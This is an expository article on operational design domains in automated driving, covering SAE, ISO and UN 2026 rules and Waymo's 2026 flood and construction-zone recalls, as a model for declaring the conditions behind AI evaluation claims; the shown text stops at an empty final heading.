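# Operational Design Domains from Automated Driving as a Model for Declaring AI Evaluation Conditions

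## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer's safety claim has a form like "safe on dry motorways below a stated speed". A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk or rate of harmful behaviour stays below some level. Because the driving claim includes its conditions, everyone involved can know in advance that it doesn't cover a wet road. Safety claims about AI models are often as short as "the model refuses harmful requests". Readers can't tell from this whether the claim holds in Swahili, for a request hidden in a photograph, or three hundred pages into a conversation.

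Could developers of general-purpose AI models, which handle almost any task a user types in, also make claims with clear limits? Answering that first requires understanding operational design domains in some detail, because they involve more than a list of conditions.

### The SAE definition

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which engineers have specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". This is the usual definition, and ASAM, an association that writes data formats for automotive testing, reproduces it.

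"Feature thereof" means that the domain belongs to a function, so a motorway pilot and a parking assistant in the same car each have their own ODD. According to ASAM, a motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD that includes both, not two. "Specifically designed" ties the domain to what the engineers intended, so getting through a snowstorm once does not add snow to a car's domain. "Presence or absence" covers things that must be there, such as lane markings, and things that must not, such as pedestrians. The conditions named in the definition are examples, not a complete list.

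SAE grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the operational design domain matters most at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need that person as long as it stays inside its domain. A level 5 system would have no domain limits to declare.

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and that its definition of an operational design domain has no link to the world outside the design. The second objection matters more because it concerns a confusion that is very common in practice.

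### Design, place and moment

*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives separate names to three things that people conflate. The ODD is a specification of the system. The *target operational domain* describes the place where the system will run. The *current operational domain* is what surrounds the vehicle right now.

ASAM gives an example comparing the first two. A city has traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, sometimes dense, with cyclists but no lorries, and its weather includes fog and snow. A vehicle's ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h, light to medium traffic, no cyclists, sun and rain. The vehicle's lower top speed is not a problem, because it only has to cope with faster traffic around it. But the dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow fall outside its ODD, so ASAM concludes that the vehicle is not permitted to drive itself in that city.

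ISO's text is inconsistent about how the place where a system operates should relate to the design. ISO writes in one paragraph that the place will "often" contain more than the design covers, and two paragraphs later that the design can be expected to cover everything in the place. The first statement probably describes what happens and the second what should happen. Where the place does exceed the design, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

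Shakeri puts the relation into simple mathematics. Take a set of attributes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, an attribute being one dimension of the domain, such as road type, and let *D*₁ to *D*ₙ be the values each can take. The operational domain, the whole space of possible surroundings, is then every combination of values:

OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

An ODD specification is a set of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". The ODD is the part of the OD for which all of them are true. Checking whether a vehicle is inside its ODD means evaluating those statements for its current surroundings.

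Shakeri's example has three statements: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Three road types, each with or without pedestrians, give six combinations, and the specification allows one. Speed varies continuously, so including it makes the number of combinations infinite, and nobody can test them all. Boundaries are easy to state inconsistently, even in an example this simple. Shakeri's prose sets the limit at "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula uses "less than" 60, so the two disagree on whether a car doing exactly 60 is within the domain.

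### How the standards sort conditions

ISO 34503 grew out of a British document, PAS 1883, whose technical author was Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The British Standards Institution has since turned it into a companion to the ISO standard, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). Both taxonomies start from the same three classes:

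- **Scenery** is everything with a fixed location: road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels, signs. A drawbridge counts, because it opens and closes but stays where it is.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and connectivity (radio links and satellite positioning).
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, including the vehicle itself and its speed.

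Each class is divided into categories defined by measurable values. For example, rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, heavy from 7.6 to 50, and a cloudburst above 100. Khastgir also requires a statement of the period and area the measurement covers, since rain at the car's exact location can be much heavier than the average.

Writers of an ODD may choose any level of detail, but under ISO's rules a broad attribute includes everything beneath it. An entry that just reads "rainfall" therefore includes cloudbursts, so a manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain has to write "light rain".

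Attributes also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain. A plain checklist captures such dependencies poorly, as Khastgir's sample shows. Its table marks motorways "Yes", but the text version of the same domain rules them out in rainfall, so someone with only the table would send the car onto a motorway in the rain.

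### Conditions that nobody listed

ASAM distinguishes two modes for handling conditions that a description doesn't list. A *restrictive* description places them outside the domain, while a *permissive* one places any that are in the taxonomy inside it. Shakeri's three statements don't mention weather, so under his stated default, which is permissive, the car may drive in a blizzard.

ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for the description as a whole, because the real world contains things that no taxonomy covers, and a system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed" for something its designers never thought of. Permissive descriptions are shorter and useful for very wide domains, but the writer has to think of every exclusion.

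A restrictive description of a motorway system, using figures from the standards' own examples, could look like this:

1. Road: divided motorways with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide.
2. Traffic: motor vehicles only, no pedestrians or cyclists.
3. Weather: dry, or light rain below 2.5 mm per hour.
4. Light: daylight, above 2,000 lux.
5. Speed: up to 70 km/h in the dry and up to 40 km/h in light rain.

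Fog is outside this domain even though it isn't listed. By Khastgir's standard, the third line is still incomplete because it doesn't specify the period and area over which rain is measured.

### From a list to a safety case

Listing these conditions does not by itself make a vehicle safe. According to Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, the manufacturer must also show that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence is insufficient, the manufacturer may have to narrow the conditions.

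ISO describes how to test a system against its ODD. Testers build each test scenario by taking part of the domain and adding behaviour. For example, on a two-lane motorway in light rain, a car ahead brakes hard, and the system should slow without leaving its lane. Testers then compare the whole set of scenarios with the ODD to measure its *coverage*, which is how much of the declared domain has test evidence. The tests can easily cover fewer conditions than the ODD declares. ISO also calls for tests across the boundary and beyond it, where the right response may be not to switch on. The results become evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough in a stated context.

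A *domain exit* is the moment when conditions leave the declared domain while the system is in use. Suppose the motorway system above is driving at 65 km/h when drizzle starts. It is now outside its domain, because the wet limit is 40 km/h. Its *fallback* is what it does next to reduce the risk. ISO describes three kinds: switching to a reduced mode, asking a person to take over, or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which in practice is a stable stop. In drizzle, slowing to 40 km/h is enough. In fog, no speed is inside the domain, so the system has to ask a person to take over or bring the vehicle to a stop. ISO says the vehicle should detect that it is approaching the boundary early enough to respond.

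An operational design domain depends on the vehicle being able to measure the conditions it lists. A car without a smoke sensor cannot detect that it has left a "no smoke" domain. ISO therefore requires manufacturers to define attributes so that the system can determine whether it is still inside its domain. Its standard does not cover monitoring requirements or basic test procedures, and legal duties come from regulation such as the United Nations rules of 2026.

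### The terms of AI evaluation

An *evaluation* is a test in which researchers give an AI model tasks or requests and score the results. The model's input includes a *system prompt*, which contains the instructions that a developer or operator supplies before the user's input, for example to act as a bank's assistant and discuss only banking. The *type* of the user's input may be text, image, audio or a file. *Context length* is the amount the model processes at once, including the system prompt and earlier conversation. Developers count it in tokens, which are fragments of text often shorter than a word.

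A *tool* is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a way to run code. The *harness* is the software around the model in a test. It delivers the prompts, connects the tools, manages the model's memory, and sets retries and limits. *Safeguards* are protections added around a model, such as classifiers that sort requests and block certain kinds. *Deployment conditions* are those that real users, and companies building products on the model, create after its release, and they may differ greatly from the test conditions.

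The pairing below is a first sketch of how the driving attributes might carry over to AI evaluation. Two published proposals for AI have their own taxonomies.

| Driving attribute | Possible AI counterpart | Example of a declared value |
|---|---|---|
| Road type and region | Language and subject of requests | English and French; banking questions |
| Weather and light | Input type and quality | Typed text; no images or audio |
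| Other road users | Users, and outside content the model reads | Registered customers; no web pages |
| Speed | Context length | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Connectivity | Tools and network access | One search tool; no running of code |
| State of the vehicle itself | System prompt, harness and safeguards | One fixed system prompt; request classifier on |

The last row is hard to classify in driving too. ISO covers the vehicle's internal state in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions", but one interview study found that many practitioners would rather include it in the domain itself.

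### What engineers find hard

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people about defining domains for perception functions. These functions recognise what is around an automated vehicle and rely on machine learning more than its other parts do. Seven interviewees worked for suppliers that build sensor systems for carmakers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. A focus group of four interviewees then voted on which of the reported difficulties to keep.

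All 13 interviewees accepted the SAE definition of an ODD, but most called it incomplete. They said it left out the state of the vehicle's sensors and of the driver, such as whether the driver is drunk. They had no common procedure for writing an ODD. One worked from the intended use to the conditions. Another started with a draft domain, cut the uses down to fit it, and widened both as the team learned what the system could do. Carmakers, and even teams within one carmaker, used the term differently, and the supplier had to build for all of them. Engineers received phrases like "good weather conditions" with no explanation of what they meant.

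Engineers have to make assumptions, for instance that a measured quantity changes linearly, but the documents often did not mark them as assumptions, so people who worked on the system later could not tell them from facts. Software developers had little part in defining the conditions their software would face. Interviewees knew of no standard method for telling whether a domain was complete. When developers did not know the right context for a system, they started with a very narrow domain and widened it only after proving each small extension safe, which could lengthen development or make the system overcautious.

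This study is small, covers mostly one supplier, and is partly out of date. The interviewees complained most strongly about the lack of a standard, but ISO 34503 appeared the following year, and ASAM (2025) has since released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a shared format for describing domains. Completeness is still a problem because, as ASAM acknowledged in its earlier concept paper for OpenODD, no list of attributes can be exhaustive. A description can be complete only relative to a chosen list, with every attribute on that list marked as inside or outside the domain.

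Heyn and colleagues point out that engineers limit a machine-learned function to certain conditions when they select its training data, often without stating those conditions. For example, a perception system trained almost entirely on daytime images is limited to daytime even if nobody wrote that down. The people who choose the data then have to keep it consistent with the written domain, but they may not know what that domain contains if they didn't help write it.

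## The United Nations rules of 2026 for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving: Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185). Under these rules, the operational design domain (ODD) is a legal document as well as an engineering one. The manufacturer must describe it, base a safety case on it, and take responsibility for what the vehicle does when conditions fall outside it.

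R185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to a summary by the Forum's parent organisation, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2026). Neither set of rules covers driver assistance, where a person is still driving.

### Two treaties and what is in force

The Forum voted twice because countries have joined different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the other parties accept that approval. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The 1958 agreement has 62 parties, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. More than half of them voted, all in favor. Thirteen countries voted for the 1998 version.

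Press reports called both sets of rules "adopted", which was premature for R185. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. R185 enters into force on the day of adoption, which should be at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) incorrectly reported that this would happen "roughly one month" after the vote. As of December 2026, no manufacturer can hold an approval under R185, and nobody knows how strictly authorities will apply it.

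The June vote established GTR 26, but a global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country brings it into national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party starts its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and tells the Forum in writing if it cannot. This may take a while in the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues vehicle regulation documents, records that NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on an update to guidance that will remain voluntary. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to revise its standards "in the coming years".

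China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's industry ministry had announced in June that the country's national standards would build on the global regulation with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

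### What the manufacturer writes

Under R185 and GTR 26, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain as part of the safety case, and the rules do not prescribe a single list of roads and weather. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the domain as "the conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate", which is shorter than SAE's definition but still ties the domain to a single feature.

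The ODD description has to cover attributes, their possible values, and the dependencies between them. The draft guidance on the safety case that accompanies the rules, at paragraph 7.3.1.3 of R185 and 5.3.1.3 of GTR 26, mentioned dependencies between ODD "parameters". *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from WMG at the University of Warwick, proposed replacing "parameters" with "attributes and their respective values", because a dependency can hold between particular values as well as between whole attributes.

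For the motorway system in the previous section, "maximum speed depends on rainfall" records a dependency between two attributes, but nobody could test a car against it. A description that followed WMG's wording would give the figures, 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in light rain, which an assessor could check with a rain gauge and the car's speed record.

WMG also objected to the condition "no new behaviours or traffic flows" in the same guidance. Its amendment refers instead to traffic density and types of moving element, and adds "traffic behaviour" to the part about traffic laws. WMG argued that the original sentence was factually wrong because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. A domain can list cyclists and dense traffic, but it doesn't record how the local cyclists ride or how drivers merge. Two cities could therefore match on every attribute and still pose different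 problems for a car, in which case evidence from one would not automatically apply to the other, even though both are inside the declared domain.

The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, and it is not final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the Forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The regulators evidently don't regard the description of the ODD as settled, since it is on the list of topics for a second phase of rule-making, whose drafts are due by January 2029.

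### From the description to the evidence

Each set of rules has an annex on how to derive tests from a domain (Annex 7 of R185, Annex 5 of GTR 26). According to the documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, the annex covers ODD analysis, scenario generation and behavioural competencies, which are things the vehicle must be able to do, such as making room for a merging lorry. There are three kinds of scenario. For the motorway system, a nominal scenario might be a car ahead slowing gently in light rain, a critical one a car cutting in at close range, and a failure scenario the loss of a camera. Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

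Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the regulation as requiring manufacturers to set metrics and targets for "reasonable ODD coverage", and argues that covering scenarios alone is not sufficient. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation. Its underlying point is still sound, because ten thousand simulated cut-ins on a dry road provide no evidence about cut-ins in the rain. The manufacturer must judge how much coverage is "reasonable" and defend that judgement to whoever assesses the safety case.

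This reliance on argument is deliberate. Japan's representative told the Forum in March that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria, according to the meeting reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules have no single "bright-line performance metric". Without a common examination, the domain description largely determines what a manufacturer has to prove. A manufacturer that includes snow in the domain must produce evidence about snow. A manufacturer without that evidence can leave snow out, but its vehicles must then handle snow as a domain exit. Two manufacturers' safety cases may be hard to compare, however.

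This scheme may not fit "end-to-end" systems well, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. Japan submitted a paper on these systems in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper cites limited insight into how the model reaches decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the problems first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. This is the part of driving regulation closest to general-purpose AI models, and the least developed.

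### What happens at the boundary

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish two kinds of feature. An ADSF-1 feature can rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must be ready to take over, while an ADSF-2 feature must work without one. For both, the last resort is a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's counterpart to ISO's minimal risk condition. A British paper from September 2026 lists what can make it necessary: a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown, a domain exit, or a handover in which the fallback user fails to take control.

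SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting a draft passage that allowed ADSF-2 features to meet a lower standard. Under the proposed wording, both kinds of feature must aim, after a domain exit, to stop the vehicle in a safe location and in line with traffic rules. The rules define when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how to reach it or exactly what it should look like. In UNECE's published guidance, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights.

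The safety of a stop depends on where the vehicle comes to rest. Canada has proposed naming three possible resting positions: in the lane, on the shoulder, and in a parking spot. On a motorway in fog, stopping in the lane is far more dangerous than stopping in either of the other two.

For ADSF-1 features, the difficult period is the handover, such as when fog appears and the motorway system asks its user to take over. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed a series of amendments on handovers. They point out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want the system to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe handover, or if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. They also want a visual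 warning, joined by a sound or vibration, that gets stronger if the user does not respond. The proposals show how much about the handover is still unsettled.

All these duties depend on the vehicle detecting when it leaves its domain, as ISO requires. Under the UN rules, exits can also be detected through reports on vehicles that were driving themselves where they should not have been.

### Monitoring and incident reports

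Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after sale and report certain occurrences, including operation outside the ODD. Stakeholders reached a compromise on the guidance for this occurrence in July 2026. The text now refers to "an ADS feature" rather than the whole system, and it replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which removes a suggestion of blame. For the motorway pilot, an example of such a failure would be the feature switching itself on in fog.

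A second reportable occurrence is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that this duty does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop. Under a revised text from July, a failure means that the vehicle did not reach a safe state in the way documented in the manufacturer's own safety case. The drafting group removed the provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of vehicles whose chosen position may have contributed to a collision until the second phase.

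Investigators have something definite to check when they measure a vehicle against its manufacturer's own declaration, but a manufacturer that documents an undemanding response will have fewer failures to report. The European Commission has since proposed refining the classes of occurrence with objective, measurable criteria, in a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The Commission is also testing measures that could give a warning before anyone is hurt. It applied several to SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.832. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But both measures track closeness to other vehicles. A car driving outside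 its domain on an empty road would not stand out on either, so they cannot replace a check that the car is within its domain.

Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. The British paper sets out three options for what an ADSF-2 vehicle should record after a domain exit, a question still under discussion.

### The required level and who checks it

Within its domain, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", the standard given in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The standard does not specify a crash rate. A proposed passage in the guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept, allows for national differences, and leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. This avoids false precision, but it also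 leaves an important choice to the manufacturer.

Under R185, a national approval authority checks the claim before the vehicle goes on sale. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews the safety case, and runs tests to confirm it. A British paper from September 2026 found that section 8 of R185 has no provision for assessing some of the requirements in sections 6 and 7, and that some of its assessments match no requirement. It raises the question of whether section 8 should be kept, changed or removed.

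GTR 26 has nearly the same technical content but doesn't guarantee an outside check before sale. Whether there is one depends on national law, and in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The same domain description could therefore get an independent assessment before sale in Germany but not in Texas.

### Two earlier approaches

For years, describing a domain was only recommended. DGITM (2022), from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, quotes American guidance from 2017 under which companies "are encouraged to define and document" the ODD of each system. Two binding rules followed before those of 2026, and they took opposite approaches.

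UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers automated lane-keeping. The regulation itself sets the outer limits of the domain. Systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and the top speed was at first 60 km/h. The manufacturer still describes an ODD, but only "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". Because the limits are fixed, regulators know roughly what every approved system will face and can write specific tests. However, widening the domain requires changing the law, as the Forum did when it later raised the speed limit to 130 km/h.

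EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and leaves the manufacturer to describe its own ODD. The European Commission supplies parameters for the traffic scenarios, criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, and a list of data to report from vehicles in use. A report from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, gives separate technical guidance on describing an ODD and generating scenarios from it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation. It was published on 4 March 2026 and is in force.

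| Rule | Who sets the domain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The law sets outer limits; the manufacturer describes an ODD inside them | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer | In force, as amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The manufacturer | Draft; objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | The manufacturer | Established; each country decides how to bring it into law |

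R185 follows the European approach and extends it to many more countries. This approach seems to suit general-purpose AI models better, because no legislator could specify one narrow set of uses for them in advance.

### What gives the declaration its force

In the driving rules, the domain description gets its force from five features that work together. An AI developer could easily copy the description without them.

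The manufacturer is the named author of the description and is responsible for it. Regulators are already considering other arrangements. Britain has examined whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. It warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The European Commission proposes dividing duties between the manufacturer that designs a vehicle and the company that operates it.

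The attributes are measurable, so "light rain" has the same definition for the engineer, the car and the assessor. Evidence is tied to these attributes, so every addition to the domain requires more evidence. The manufacturer also has a duty at the domain's boundary, so it can't simply disown whatever happens outside the conditions it chose.

The fifth feature is an assessor who doesn't work for the manufacturer. Without one, the manufacturer picks the domain, decides how much coverage is reasonable, interprets "competent and careful", and then judges its own argument. R185 provides for such an assessor, while GTR 26 leaves the matter to each country.

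## The Waymo flood recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty robotaxi drove onto a flooded road and the water carried it into a creek. Its operator, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had no software fix ready, so that same day it narrowed the conditions in which its whole fleet was allowed to drive. That worked quickly, but more of its cars were caught in floods later that year.

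### What the car did

Waymo had carried passengers in San Antonio only since February, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). About two weeks before the April incident, floodwater stranded another of its empty cars elsewhere in the city. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain on 20 April. At 2:48 pm that day, the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026) confirmed that a warning for the north-east of the county would run until 5 pm.

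The best account of the car's behaviour is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. More generally, according to the filing, a Waymo on higher-speed roads "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The filing leaves the field for the cause empty, so the reason isn't publicly known.

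The recall covers all 3,791 Waymo vehicles that run the fifth or sixth generation of the company's software and can drive without a human driver. The filing lists the share with the defect as 100%, meaning that every vehicle had the same flaw, though not every one would necessarily have driven into a flood.

The filing doesn't name San Antonio, mention the earlier stranding, or give the hour at which the car entered the water. The hour matters because a stricter weather rule could have kept the car off that road if the flood warning was already out, but might have taken effect too late if it wasn't.

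### A restriction before a fix

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions in which its cars were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Because Waymo owned all 3,791 vehicles, it could apply the change to every one of them on 20 April without waiting for owners to bring them in.

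Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, four days after the restriction took effect. Sources differ on when the company told the regulator, but the order of events is the same in each. The filing has a submission date of 6 May, while the regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the manufacturer's report to 1 May. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives 30 April. The 1 May and 6 May dates may refer to different steps in the paperwork, since Waymo's next recall shows the same five-day gap.

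Local press accounts are less reliable about the order of these events. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles after a second flood, in Atlanta in May, but the recall was already public by then and had not taken the fleet off the road.

The permanent fix took much longer. On 11 May the regulator noted that the remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it. In the meantime, safety in floods depended largely on keeping cars away from them. By the time San Antonio passengers could ride again in September, Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust its routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio.

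### Measuring the boundary in time

That protection failed in Atlanta on 20 May, exactly a month after the first incident, when another empty Waymo became stuck in standing water during a sudden downpour. The restriction was in place, but the signals meant to activate it came too late. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that the flood came before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's internal triggers could take effect.

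Rainfall is also a poor measure of flooding. The standards described earlier classify rain by how much falls in an hour, but the depth of water on a street also depends on the ground and the drains, so rain that leaves one street passable could make another impassable. In Atlanta, debris had clogged the storm drains.

The car can't easily determine on arrival whether the water is too deep, either. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explained that cars generally lack the equipment to measure the depth of a puddle precisely. Heavy rain can also scatter the laser light that Waymo's cars use to detect their surroundings. A domain that allowed "standing water up to 10 cm" would be clearly defined but of little use to a car that can't tell 10 cm from 40.

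Waymo fell back on a cruder boundary and paused service in whole cities. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) lists Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas. Waymo paused service in the Texas cities two days after the Atlanta flood because forecasts predicted severe weather. Even a citywide pause depends on timing. On 18 November, two Waymos got into trouble on flooded San Francisco streets, although the company had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, Waymo again announced a pause based on a forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

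A forecast gives Waymo more time to act than a weather alert or the sight of water ahead, but stopping service on a forecast means passengers lose it on many days when no street floods. A company that can't measure exactly when conditions become unsafe has to rule out some safe conditions too.

### Was the flood inside the domain?

The recall filing never uses the term "operational design domain", and an "approved scope of operation" may not be the same thing. Waymo has published its declared domain for California in *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). That document doesn't apply to Texas, so it doesn't establish what Waymo had declared for San Antonio, but it shows how the company describes its system.

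The California domain includes all speed limits, all times of day and every type of road that a ride-hailing car can reach. For weather, it includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" except widespread snow or ice on the road. On an ordinary reading, a flooded street is inside this domain, even if a flood is considered a state of the road and not weather, because the only road-surface conditions excluded are snow and ice.

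The car's behaviour suggests the same for San Antonio. SAE's definition depends on what engineers specifically designed a system for, and Waymo's software responded to floodwater by slowing down. Its designers had evidently considered floods, but this response was inadequate on faster roads.

Which part of the safety claim failed depends on whether flooding was inside the domain. If it was outside, the claim about driving inside the domain still holds, and the failure was that the car detected it had left the domain but didn't carry out its fallback. The California statement describes the intended fallback as a minimal risk condition whenever a car meets conditions outside its operating parameters. If flooding was inside the domain, the incident is a counterexample to the claim that the car drives safely in all rain, and Waymo would need test evidence on floods before making that claim again.

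Whether a flooded street counts as outside the domain also affects safety statistics. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a company could count every flooded street as outside its domain, it could leave the resulting accidents out of such a figure. A fleet that stays parked during storms also avoids conditions in which people keep driving, so a fair comparison would have to exclude those storms from the human record as well.

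Treating floods as a hazard inside the domain seems the better choice for any car that drives in heavy rain. Waymo has excluded the weather that makes floods likely, but a car can still reach deep water before anyone has declared the weather dangerous, as happened in Atlanta. The car then needs to stop in front of the water, whether or not the domain includes floods.

### Closed lanes on permitted freeways

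Waymo's other recalls of 2026 concern conditions that are even harder to exclude. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The second recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars better at recognising closures. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.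 Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

This time a software fix followed within weeks. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved how the cars recognized construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, according to the filing. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, possibly because the restart was gradual.

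The June software didn't prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed lanes, which covers 4,488 vehicles and had no permanent remedy by the end of the month. None of these reports gives the distance driven, so we can't tell from them whether the June software made such incidents rarer per mile.

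The map is of limited help here. Waymo can mark a construction zone that a highway agency has announced, and its June remedy included steps to do so, but it can't mark cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. No map showed the police vehicles that one Waymo tried to pass on 6 November while they were slowing traffic. Forecasts don't cover these hazards either, and the hazards appear on roads where the car is allowed to drive. Only excluding the whole freeway network reliably keeps a car away from them, and Waymo and the DMV chose to do that. If Waymo wants to include freeways in its domain, its cars must be able to handle a closed lane.

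### Does a declaration shift the blame?

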